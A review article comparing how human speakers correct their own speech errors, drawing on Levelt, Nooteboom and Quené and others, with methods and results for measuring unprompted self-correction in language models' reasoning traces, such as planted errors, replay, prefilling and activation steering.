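# Measuring spontaneous self-repair in language models' reasoning and generation

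## How speakers repair themselves, and what is different about a language model

In self-repair, speakers correct their own words within the same turn, mostly without being asked. *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (Levelt, 1983) gives a typical example from people describing drawings of coloured dots: "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue." The speaker said a direction where a colour was needed, noticed the mistake, and went back to correct it.

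Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce text that looks like self-repair. Partway through a sum, a model may write "wait, that should be 14" and continue from the new number without being told to check. Psycholinguists have counted, classified and timed such corrections in speech for more than forty years, and they use them as evidence about how people monitor what they say. Much of their method transfers to models, but some of it depends on facts about mouths, ears and time that have no counterpart in generated text.

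### The parts of a repair

In the sentence about the dots, "left" is the reparandum, the stretch that the repair replaces or qualifies. The speaker says two more words, "again to", and then breaks off at a point called the cut-off. The distance from the reparandum to the cut-off is the delay, here three syllables. Next comes an editing term, "uh", where other speakers might say "sorry", "no" or "or rather". The speaker then goes back to "from", the word before "left", and repeats it, which Levelt calls retracing. "Pink" is the alteration, the new material that replaces "left".

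His corpus came from 53 Dutch speakers, who each described 53 patterns so that a listener could draw them from the tape. The 2,809 descriptions contained 959 repairs, or about one in every three descriptions, and individual speakers made between 1 and 49. Pairs of trained assistants sorted the repairs by what seemed to have prompted them.

| Type of repair | Number | What the speaker does | Example, translated |
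| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error repair | 399 | replaces something wrong | "Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black" |
| Appropriateness repair | 290 | makes a correct expression clearer or more exact | "a blue spot, a blue disc" |
| Covert repair | 236 | hesitates or repeats words, and changes nothing | "Then right, uh, grey" |
| Change of message | 10 | drops one idea to say another first | "We go straight on or … We come in via red" |
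| Unclassifiable | 24 | | |

The repairs were hard to sort. The largest batch shared by one pair of judges contained 514 repairs, and the two initially agreed on 73% of them. They discussed the rest, and a third judge decided the cases on which they still disagreed.

Nearly a third of the repairs did not correct an error. Of the 399 error repairs, 369 replaced a wrong word and only 8 a wrong sound, whereas most of the precise timing data below come from sound errors. Repairs are called covert when the speaker is presumed to have caught some trouble before saying it. In an overt repair, both the trouble and the change are audible. Levelt made little use of his covert cases because he could not tell what the speaker had caught, or whether there had been anything to catch.

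Speakers used an editing term, such as "no" or "uh", in 62% of error repairs but in only 28% of appropriateness repairs. "No" and "sorry" mostly followed errors, while "dus" (Dutch for "so" or "thus") never did. "Uh" was more common when speakers stopped soon after the trouble began. Among repairs of wrong words, they used it in 33% of those where they broke off inside the word and in 15% of those where they kept talking for a syllable or more after it. The counterpart in model text is the revision marker, a word such as "wait" or "actually" that signals a possible repair. Searching for such words could miss many repairs, since more than a third of the spoken error repairs had no editing term.

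### How often speakers catch their errors

A collection of repairs leaves out the errors that speakers don't correct, so it cannot give a detection rate by itself. Levelt could calculate one because he could check every colour name in the 2,809 descriptions against the pattern the speaker was describing. He found 472 wrong colour names. Speakers corrected 218 of them (46%) and left the other 254 uncorrected.

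When speakers named the wrong colour, they repaired about 15% of the errors that came early in a phrase and 57% of the 329 that came at its end. The other 143 errors were spread over three earlier positions, the smallest with 23 cases, so the estimate for early errors is less precise. Levelt concluded that speakers pay more attention to their own words near the end of a phrase.

Repair rates vary between collections of speech errors. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020), a review of the field, cites re-analyses of Meringer's classic collection, in which speakers corrected 70–80% of sound errors and 50–63% of word errors. Meringer wrote the repairs down from memory, as Levelt points out. Meringer probably missed uncorrected slips more often than corrected ones, which would raise these percentages.

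Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that people detect more errors in the speech of others than in their own, with the same balance between errors of meaning and errors of form. Later in the same review, though, they describe detection as frequently better for one's own speech under normal hearing, so it is less clear than the first statement suggests whose errors people detect better.

Speakers and their audience tend to correct different errors. To build *SPACER*, a dataset of corrections, Upadhye, Li and Futrell (2025) took 576 utterances from recorded conversations in which the speaker had replaced a word, removed the repair so that the original word remained, and mixed in 480 utterances that the speaker had left alone. They asked 66 people to correct the transcripts. Readers changed a word in 45% of the trials where the speaker had made a repair, and in 22% of the others. Speakers tended to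 repair words that were far from the alternative in meaning and sound, while readers tended to fix words that resembled something more plausible. The readers also did not agree well with one another (Cohen's kappa was 0.213, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Readers don't know what the speaker meant to say, and every judge of a language model's output has the same limitation.

### Timing a repair

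Researchers time two intervals in a self-repair. The error-to-cut-off interval runs from the start of the wrong word or sound to the moment the speaker breaks off, and includes the time taken to notice the error and stop speaking. The cut-off-to-repair interval runs from that moment to the start of the correction, and shows how long the speaker then needs to have a replacement ready.

The first interval measures detection only if speakers stop as soon as they notice trouble. Levelt proposed that they do, within about 200 milliseconds, and called this the main interruption rule. Delayed cut-offs fell at the end of a phrase in 66% of cases, against 58% at matched points in sentences without repairs, which could mean that speakers notice the trouble but finish the phrase before stopping. If so, speakers who broke off right after the reparandum should have stopped at phrase endings less often,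 but they did so more often, in 74% of cases. Levelt therefore attributed the pattern to better detection at phrase endings and kept the rule, except that speakers tend to finish a word that isn't itself wrong. They cut into the reparandum in 23% of error repairs but only 7% of appropriateness repairs.

Timing data from real conversation count against the rule that speakers stop as soon as they notice an error. Blackmer and Mitton (1991), in *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech*, measured 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Many callers began the corrected version sooner after the cut-off than any model of the time allowed. They concluded that people can plan a correction while they are still talking. If so, a speaker who has noticed an error may keep going until the replacement is ready, and the interval from error to cut-off includes some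 waiting as well as the time taken to detect the error.

Natural slips are rare and hard to time, so researchers provoke them in the laboratory, for example with tongue twisters. In *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*, Nooteboom and Quené (2019) showed Dutch students four words with easily confused consonants, such as "water rapper roeper wallen", and had them say the sequence as fast as possible, three times from the screen and three times from memory. Two experiments with 57 speakers in total yielded over 1,100 repaired errors. In the second experiment, when the wrong sound was at the beginning of a word, speakers broke off on average 181 ms after it started and began the replacement about 153 ms later. When it was in the middle of a word, the corresponding times were 164 ms and about 207 ms.

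Speakers also repaired errors more often at the start of a word than in the middle. Depending on the word's place in the four-word sequence, they repaired between 59% and 73% of errors on initial consonants and between 26% and 56% of errors on medial ones. Nooteboom and Quené argue that speakers pay less attention to the later sounds in a word because those sounds are predictable once the word has begun. Repair rates fell from the first word of the sequence to the last, but the fall was not statistically reliable. Levelt found that repair rates rose towards the end of a phrase, but the two results need not conflict, because a list of unrelated words has no phrases and no message to plan.

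The other standard method, the SLIP task, primes people to exchange sounds. Participants silently read word pairs that appear once a second. The last few pairs before the target have their first consonants in the opposite order to the target's. A row of question marks then cues participants to say the target aloud, and some say "bood geer" for "good beer". In *Testing a Theory of Repairing Segmental Speech Errors* (2019), Nooteboom and Quené re-analysed two such experiments with a total of 230 participants. The times from error to cut-off had two peaks, roughly 500 ms apart. Gauvin and Hartsuiker place the earlier peak at around 140 ms.

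The usual interpretation is that speakers detect some errors in inner speech, before saying the word, and others only after saying it. Nooteboom and Quené fitted two bell curves to the logarithms of the times and found the boundary between early and late detection at 432 ms. Of the errors that the task had primed, 235 were detected early and 38 late. Of all other errors, 65 were detected early and 114 late. Because the curves overlap, the boundary misclassifies some cases.

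About a tenth of the repairs in these experiments (44 of 439) started with no measurable pause after the cut-off, which is more than a smooth distribution of pauses would contain. The speaker must have had the right word ready before stopping. Nooteboom and Quené argue that the replacement is usually a word that was active all along, competing with the error to be spoken, and the later study *Some properties of mental speech preparation* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. If so, a repair involves less new planning than it seems to.

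### How speakers notice: the perceptual loop and conflict

Levelt tentatively proposed the perceptual loop theory, which holds that speakers notice their errors using the same system that decodes other people's speech. This system decodes both what they say aloud and their inner speech, and they compare the decoded message with the one they intended. The theory doesn't require a separate decoding system for monitoring, since speakers already need one to understand others. It would also explain why speakers often continue for several syllables after a wrong word, whereas a monitor built into word retrieval should detect the error at once.

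The inner half of the loop is meant to explain how speakers can stop before they have had time to hear an error, as when someone says "v- horizontal" without waiting to hear "vertical". Roelofs (2020) notes in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* that speakers sometimes stop 100–150 ms after an error begins, whereas Gauvin and Hartsuiker put the time needed to hear a word, recognise it and stop at 350–400 ms.

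The main evidence against the theory comes from people with brain damage. Some patients understand speech well and catch other people's errors but miss their own. One woman who could hardly make sense of any sound still corrected many of her own sound errors, but ignored her errors of meaning. If a single comprehension system detected all these errors, the abilities should fail together. Roelofs replies that self-monitoring also needs a comparison step, which damage can impair separately, and that an injury may block outside sound while sparing the inner loop. The defence is fair, but it lets the theory fit almost any pattern of damage.

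Experiments with noise have given mixed results. Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe one in which speakers who could not hear themselves caught 19% of voicing errors (such as "b" for "p"), against 72% with normal hearing. Yet in the SLIP experiments, loud noise did not lower the rate of late detection, which should depend on hearing. But *Late speech error monitoring is impaired …* (Buch, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2025), a conference poster, reports that the late stage of monitoring suffers when speakers cannot hear their own voice.

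The conflict theory does without listening. When a speaker names a picture of a cat, "cat" becomes active, and so to a lesser degree does "dog". Normally one candidate is far ahead. When two are nearly level the risk of error is high, and the closeness of the race can itself serve as the alarm. Nozari, Dell and Schwartz built this into a computer model in 2011, and Gauvin and Hartsuiker reproduced it. They defined conflict as the negative logarithm of the difference in activation between the winner and the runner-up, so that a narrow lead gives a high value:

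conflict = −ln(A_winner − A_runner-up)

In 10,000 simulated namings, their model produced 9,768 correct words and 216 errors of meaning. Conflict averaged 2.88 on the correct trials and 4.96 on the errors. A conflict threshold that flagged 1% of correct words caught 38% of the errors.

Those last figures amount to about 98 false alarms (1% of 9,768) and about 82 hits (38% of 216). Even a detector that separates the two groups this well flags more correct words than wrong ones, because correct words are so much more common. The same arithmetic applies when researchers count a model's revision markers as signs of error.

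Gauvin and Hartsuiker object that the original conflict theory explains how speakers detect errors but not how they repair them. They propose that high conflict triggers a boost to everything active, which increases the strongest candidate's lead over the others. In their simulations, a threefold boost cut errors of meaning by about 35%. They call it steering when the boost arrives before the speaker chooses the word and so prevents the error.

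Roelofs disputes the brain evidence for the conflict theory. Its proponents locate conflict detection in the anterior cingulate cortex, towards the front of the brain, but that region also responds differently to tasks that involve no conflict between responses. In some studies its error signal shrank as conflict grew. He adds that the patients whose data supported the theory corrected themselves after speaking aloud, so nobody knows whether they had caught the error internally. His first objection bears more on where the brain detects conflict than on whether conflict predicts error. The simulations show that conflict can predict error in principle, but the dispute between the two theories remains unresolved.

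### Repairs that nobody hears

If speakers inspect inner speech, they might fix some errors before saying them. *The covert repair hypothesis* (Postma and Kolk, 1993) explains disfluency as a side effect of these repairs. Correcting an error internally interferes with the speech in progress, and the listener hears a hesitation, a repetition or a prolonged sound. The paper extends this account to stuttering, proposing that people who stutter have trouble forming error-free speech plans and so must constantly repair them.

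Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe SLIP experiments that provide some independent evidence that speakers apparently detect and stop errors before saying them. When the primed exchange would have produced a taboo word, participants made fewer slips than when it would have produced a neutral one, and their skin response rose even when they said nothing wrong.

The weak step is inferring a repair from a hesitation, because people also hesitate when a word is slow to come. In Levelt's data on colour names, speakers hesitated more before rarer colour words (a rank correlation of −0.74 between hesitation and word frequency), but their outright colour errors showed no reliable link with frequency. If the hesitations had been colour errors caught in time, hesitations and errors should have followed a similar pattern. Levelt interpreted the hesitations as trouble retrieving the word's form, which can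 happen without any error.

Nooteboom and Quené argue from timing that speakers very rarely repair sound errors covertly, before the wrong sound comes out. If they often did, the time from error to cut-off would be negative in many cases. Those errors would go unheard, so the distribution of recorded times would be cut off abruptly at zero. Instead, it tapers to almost nothing before it reaches zero, so few cases can be missing. Speakers evidently need longer to stop than to start, and the beginning of the error slips out even when they have caught it internally.

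This is a change from Nooteboom and Quené's earlier model in *Self-monitoring and feedback*, which allowed a speaker to repair an error covertly, or even to replace it covertly with another error. The newer argument is sound within its scope, but it assumes that any missing cases belong to the same smooth distribution as the visible ones, and Nooteboom and Quené concede that it could miss an entirely different process. They also leave open the possibility that speakers often make covert repairs to wording, grammar or appropriateness. Levelt's corpus was full of such problems, so the dispute remains open for most ordinary speech.

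### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are chunks of text. A common word is usually one token, a rare word splits into several, and punctuation marks and digits have tokens too. The model's vocabulary typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given a text, the model computes the probability that each of them comes next. A simple program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats with the lengthened text until the program picks a token that means "stop".

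Models do better on hard problems when they write out their working first. This written working is called the model's trace, or chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to write a long trace before answering, largely by rewarding attempts that end in a correct result. These traces often contain phrases like "wait" and "let me check that", and are the richest source of possible self-repairs.

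A correction in a trace is an overt repair, just as a correction in an answer is. The model produces the trace and the answer in the same way, one token after another, and a researcher with access to the raw text can read both. Whatever corresponds to inner speech lies in the computation that precedes each token, although many chatbots make the trace seem like inner speech by hiding it or showing only a summary.

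### What changes for the measurements

A language model's text preserves the order of its tokens, but their timing reveals little about self-repair. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one, and the pauses a user sees depend mostly on the server. Some services make predictable passages arrive faster by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check, but that speedup reflects how the service is set up. So there is no 500 ms gap to look for, and no repair that starts after zero milliseconds. Levelt's measure of delay transfers to models better than measures in milliseconds do, because it counts syllables. For models, the distance from an error to the first sign of detection can be counted in tokens, sentences or steps of reasoning.

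The interval between cut-off and repair also means something different for a model. A speaker gains as much time by staying silent as by saying "uh", but a model does no computation between tokens, so a pause would not help it. If it writes "wait, let me recheck", each of those tokens adds a round of computation before it has to produce the replacement. The revision marker may therefore help produce the repair, though experiments are needed to show whether it does in a given case.

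A model of this kind cannot delete a token once it has written it, and that token influences everything after it. In this respect a trace resembles speech more than human writing, where the author can delete a wrong word without the reader knowing. However, some newer systems, known as diffusion language models, can revise a whole stretch of text before finishing it, and a model that edits a file can delete what it wrote there. But in ordinary generation, every written error stays in the text. This is very convenient for researchers, but it can also cause further errors, because a wrong number can pull later steps towards it.

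The next difference matters most to the theory. Speakers prepare words before they articulate them, and both the inner loop and the early hump in the timing data depend on that lag. A model has no such lag, because choosing a token also produces it. The argument from the missing part of a distribution, which is central to the dispute about covert repair, therefore doesn't apply to models. A model's internal activity may still hold information about alternatives and about words further ahead, and researchers would have to look for covert repair there.

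When a language model generates a token, it can draw on every earlier token in its context window, the stretch of text it can handle at once. Human speakers remember the gist of what they said but soon forget the wording, and they attend to their own speech only some of the time. The perceptual loop, which Levelt had to argue for in people, is in a loose sense part of the model's design. But a model can still miss an error in its context and build on it for thousands of tokens. Because a model continues from whatever text is in its context, an experimenter can also insert an error into its reasoning and see whether it makes an unprompted correction. Errors can't be introduced as cleanly into a person's speech.

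The same property would allow a fairer comparison between one's own errors and other people's. Speakers hear their own voice through bone and know what they meant, so hearing themselves is never equivalent to hearing someone else. An experimenter can present identical words to a model, once as its own earlier text and once as a user's.

Conflict is also easier to measure in a language model. For human speakers, researchers calculate it within a simulation, but when a model's probabilities are available, they can compute the gap between the two most likely candidates for every token. A small gap may indicate a risk of error when the candidates are "14" and "15", but not when they are near-synonyms such as "big" and "large".

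The remaining difficulty is that nobody has an independent record of what a model "meant" to write. On Levelt's account, speakers check their words against a message they already have, and even he could not always tell whether a speaker had misnamed a colour or seen it wrongly. Researchers can get round the problem as he did, by choosing tasks with a right answer and scoring every statement against it. This works for arithmetic and logic, but much less well for appropriateness repairs, where the first version was not wrong and the only evidence that it fell short is that the model changed it.

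### Other uses of the term

Researchers use "self-repair" for two other things. In work on programming, it usually means that a model writes some code, a test fails, and the model is given the error message and asked to fix the program. This repair is not spontaneous because it responds to outside feedback, and that is true even if the model runs the test itself in the middle of its work. If the model fixes a bug in its own code before anything has run, the repair is spontaneous.

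In research on the inner workings of neural networks, "self-repair" means that when an experimenter switches off one component, later components partly make up for the loss, so the output changes less than expected. This can mislead anyone who tries to learn what a component does by removing it. The experimenter causes the loss, and the effect can occur even when the model has not made or corrected a mistake in its text.

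## Obtaining errors and unprompted corrections to study

Studying self-repair in a language model requires errors at known positions and unprompted corrections. Levelt got both from the same recordings of human speech, but this is harder with models because many leave their errors uncorrected, and the easiest ways to get more corrections amount to asking for them.

### What counts as unprompted

A correction is unprompted when the model's input contains no request to check or revise and no report of a problem. The input includes the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), the user's message, the output of any tools, and any words that an experimenter has inserted into the model's own text. A correction made after "Solve this problem step by step" can still be unprompted, because that instruction only requests the working, but one made after "Check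 your work before you answer" is prompted.

A one-sentence instruction can greatly change how often a model corrects itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by a method described below and counted how often it openly started again. It did so in 7.4% of responses, and in 31.7% when they added an instruction to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. The share of restarts that improved the response stayed about the same, so the instruction mainly produced more attempts.

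Output formats can have the same effect less visibly. A template with a field headed "verification" makes the model write a check, and a request for a confidence score makes it assess what it wrote. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports on 15,200 traces in which models stated their confidence as a percentage. Under a strict test, corrections in that format are not fully unprompted.

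The same paper reports that inserting expressions of uncertainty steered the models away from mistaken paths, in a test of 27,568 continuations. An inserted "wait" is therefore a prompt, even though it looks like the model's own text, whereas a "wait" that the model generates itself is part of the repair.

Inserted words can prompt revisions even when nothing is wrong. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) added either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after correct steps. According to an automated judge, one model's final version revised the step in 20.8% of cases after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next,". Human labels for 40 such cases agreed only weakly with the judge's, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

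Whether a correction is unprompted depends on the input at the time of use, so a model trained on examples of correction can still correct itself unprompted. People also learn to say "sorry, I mean" from others, and we don't call their repairs prompted for that reason. Excluding trained habits would leave almost nothing to study. Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In OLMo-3 it appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during initial training, and 4.03 times after a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning alone, which here rewarded correct final answers, rarely introduced the word. In 17 of 18 runs that started from models without it, "wait" stayed nearly absent, although accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18.

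Researchers should still report how a model was trained, because training can teach a model to imitate corrections without making it better at correcting itself. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of responses that go off topic and recover. The model then restarted more often, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed.

### Four sources of cases

| Source | What the researcher does | For | Against |
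| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural errors | samples ordinary traces and looks for mistakes | these are the errors and corrections that occur in use | mistakes may be scarce, and are hard to locate in long traces |
| Planted errors | writes a mistake into the model's text and lets the model continue | the position is known, and an error-free twin is easy to make | the model might never have made that mistake |
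| Replayed errors | cuts a trace just after a real mistake and samples new continuations | one real mistake yields many chances to correct it | someone must still find the mistakes |
| Steering | disturbs the model's internal activity while it writes | the model produces the faulty text itself | the disturbance is artificial and may continue during the correction |

Only natural errors can show how often a model corrects itself in ordinary use, and that rate depends heavily on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with instruct models on traces that contained a detected failure. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the reasoning models recovered on 40.8% of these traces and the instruct models on 17.8%. On VisualPuzzles, the figures were 23.0% and 8.4%. On the logic test LogiQA2, however, the instruct models recovered more often.

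Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, give a much lower figure. They compared the conclusion of each trace with the answer that followed, and found a wrong conclusion followed by a right answer on at most 1.9% of all problems. The model with the 1.9% figure reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of problems, so it recovered from about one wrong conclusion in nine. The count also leaves out errors that a model fixes before the trace ends, because those traces reach a right conclusion. The two papers measure different things, so their figures don't conflict.

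Natural errors are hard to label in long traces. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports asking a strong model to identify the errors in each full trace, given a reference solution. This failed for traces over 10,000 tokens. The labelling model often attributed errors to lines of reasoning that the model that wrote the trace had already abandoned. This is a serious problem for a study of self-repair, because an abandoned line may be the reparandum that the researcher wants to find. Short problems with steps that a program can check avoid most of this difficulty.

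A search that starts from errors will also miss some corrections. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes "proactive" corrections, in which a reasoning model questions an earlier step even though no overt error has appeared. Sometimes the step turns out to be correct. A sample of natural traces should therefore include correct passages as well as faulty ones.

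Replaying real errors to models makes better use of each error. In *MAGIC*, Wu, Seoh and colleagues (2025) had four trained annotators mark wrong steps in models' reasoning about photographs and write corrections. They then gave models the reasoning up to and including the wrong steps, as if it were their own, and checked whether the continuation contained the correction. Qwen2.5-VL corrected 35.0% of the errors at 7 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), 41.4% at 32 billion and 46.9% at 72 billion. The errors came from a pool of four models, so most were real mistakes made by a model other than the one being tested.

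Replay can also introduce selection bias. If a researcher collects only errors that the model left uncorrected, the model's correction rate in the original traces is zero by construction. Researchers can avoid this by cutting every trace just after its first error, whether or not the model later corrected it, and sampling several new continuations from each.

### Building a planted error and its twin

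Suppose a model writes "wait" soon after a planted error. It might have written "wait" at that point anyway. To find out, the experimenter needs a second prefix, identical except that the error is absent. Kou and colleagues built such pairs from correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error, and compared how often a revision marker followed each. Combining their method with those of other studies gives this procedure:

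1. Sample a trace from the model under test, using its normal prompt and a problem with a known answer.
2. Choose a point where everything so far is correct and the model's next sentence simply continued the reasoning. This avoids places where it was already about to revise.
3. Cut the trace there to make the error-free prefix.
4. Copy the prefix and change one thing in its last step, such as turning "3 + 4 = 7" into "3 + 4 = 6". Keep the length, layout and wording the same.
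5. Check that the change is really wrong and that it leads to a wrong answer if nobody corrects it. Otherwise a right final answer doesn't show that the model recovered.
6. Place each prefix in the model's own turn, leave the turn open, and add nothing after it. For a reasoning model, the prefix belongs inside the trace.
7. Sample the same number of continuations from both prefixes with the same settings, and code them without knowing which prefix they followed.

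The sixth step, prefilling, involves writing the start of a model's response. Many commercial services don't let users do this, and some that accept a prefix may handle it incorrectly. A simple way to check is to prefill half a sentence and see whether the model completes it.

A prefix may also differ in style from what the model continuing it would write. To compare a model at different stages of training, Kou and colleagues took prefixes from an early version and a late one, and had each version continue both sets. If a version continues the other's prefixes differently from its own, the difference in style may explain the result.

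### The same error as the user's and as the model's own

By some accounts, people detect more errors in others' speech than in their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests models for a similar difference. It places the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, and measures how often the model still reaches the right answer. If a model succeeds only when the error is in the user's message, its failure when the error is in its own response cannot be due to a lack of knowledge.

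Tsui used three sets of errors. The simplest, SCLI5, has 286 trivial mistakes, such as giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school word problems with planted reasoning errors, and PRM800K-SC has 448 problems with real errors from other models' solutions. He defined the "blind spot" as the proportion of accuracy that a model loses when the error is its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's text)

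A value of 0 means that the model does equally well in both cases, and 1 means that it never recovers from the error in its own text. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Their average accuracies were:

| Set | Error in the model's text | Same, with "Wait" appended | Error in the user's text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCLI5 | 0.499 | 0.957 | 0.910 |
| GSM8K-SC | 0.183 | 0.796 | 0.881 |
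| PRM800K-SC | 0.200 | 0.504 | 0.620 |

Appending "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 0.567 to 0.902, almost matching the 0.908 of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 0.045 to 0.793, compared with 0.894 with the mode on. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better on errors in their own text.

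These gains show that the models could correct many errors they otherwise left alone. But the corrections after "Wait" are prompted, so they measure a model's ability to correct errors and should not be counted as spontaneous repairs.

Authorship is a less certain explanation for the gap. The model has to write a new turn after an error in the user's message, but after an error in its own text, the response may already look finished. In Tsui's illustration, the model ended its turn after "The answer is 3." Appending "Wait" suggests doubt, but it also makes the model continue. "But" and "However" helped too, though less, raising accuracy on GSM8K-SC to about 0.6. Appending a neutral word such as "Next" would show how much of the gain comes from continuing alone. Tsui accepts that his design cannot separate the role from the position in the conversation, and limits his claim to the role.

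Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary training sets he examined, the median example contained no correction markers, while in two large sets of reasoning traces the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Tsui also found that internal activity differed consistently between errors in a user's text and errors in the model's own. Shifting the model's activity towards the pattern for users' errors made it correct more of its own errors. Appending "Wait" barely moved activity in that direction, so it seems to work in another way.

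### Recovery across models of different sizes

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about ordinary models. They had seven models begin solutions to mathematics problems and stopped them after 100 tokens. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, altered each opening, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division. The original model then continued from the altered text as though it had never stopped, and Llama 3.1 405B graded the answer. The researchers repeated the test with altered openings that a different model had written.

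These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command R7B | 7 | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo | 12 | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ Preview | 32 | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
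| Qwen 2.5 | 72 | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

Every model sometimes recovered, including the five with no reasoning training. In one case, Llama 3.3 was calculating a worker's pay from an opening that wrongly gave the overtime rate as 1.5 times normal. It used that figure, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected the calculation. The model could detect this error by comparing the opening with the problem statement. A model can detect a wrong product only by redoing the multiplication, so studies should count the two kinds of error separately.

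Larger models generally recovered better, but the seven tested came from different developers and two had reasoning training. The *MAGIC* results are better evidence that size itself matters because they compare three sizes of one model family.

QwQ recovered far more often from its own altered openings than from another model's. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's checking depends on writing in its usual style. Testing QwQ on an error-free version of each of the other model's openings would check this directly. If QwQ also did badly after these correct openings, the cause would be the unfamiliar style rather than the error.

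### Why planted errors may mislead

Silver and colleagues warn that their alterations may be unusually easy to catch, because the models would rarely make such mistakes themselves. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that this matters in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, where they asked whether a model that learns to correct planted errors also learns to correct natural ones.

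Researchers trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. A fifth of the worked solutions contained planted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error. For comparison, the researchers trained a second version of each model on correct solutions only and collected the errors these versions made naturally.

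Each test cut a solution just after its first error and checked whether the model's next step admitted a mistake and whether the step after that was right. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 100% of planted errors and 78% of natural ones in multiplication, but it corrected 99% of the planted errors and only 40% of the natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

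The models missed natural errors even though they had been trained on very similar planted ones, so the kind of error planted does not seem to explain the failure. When the researchers drew 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 natural multiplication errors, the exact natural error appeared at least once in over 95% of cases for every model.

The setting probably matters because a natural error often marks a step the model gets wrong. If the model recalculates that step, it may well repeat the mistake. A planted error usually sits at a step the model would have gotten right, so recalculating exposes it. The experiment covers only tiny models and two artificial tasks, and it tests whether training carries over, not whether planted errors are useful for measurement. Still, it shows that a model can detect one error much more easily than another that looks identical in the text.

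Tsui's data show a similar pattern in a larger model. When he presented planted errors from GSM8K-SC as if the user had made them, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65% of the time. When he presented 274 natural errors that the model had made and left uncorrected in the same way, it reached the right answer 10% of the time. Some of the natural errors came from olympiad-level problems, but the rate was still 12% without those. Across the models and sources of natural errors he tested, the rate for natural errors ranged from 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui says that the 64.5% blind spot reflects his controlled design and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

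Some natural errors resemble planted ones. Random sampling sometimes picks a wrong digit even though the model gave the right one a much higher probability. A researcher can identify these slips by cutting the trace just before the error and resampling the step, say, 20 times. If the error rarely returns, it was a slip, and a planted error imitates it fairly well. If it returns most of the time, the model has a persistent difficulty that an arbitrary planted error doesn't reproduce.

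### Disturbing the model's internal activity

McKenzie and colleagues used activation steering to make models produce faulty text without editing the text itself. This method adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it generates each token. They chose patterns associated with concepts unrelated to the question. For example, they asked one model how to calculate a probability while steering it towards the concept of body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability.

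They asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects, and adjusted the steering so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge model split each response wherever the text openly started over and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in under 1%. Without steering, 7,892 trials produced no restarts.

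A steered model might restart because it detected the interference itself, or only because it read its own irrelevant text. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave the same model, with steering off, the openings of responses in which the steered model had recovered. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about half of those under steering. Steering therefore makes restarts rarer and less successful. The text alone is enough to trigger a restart, so this result can be explained without assuming that the model detects the steering.

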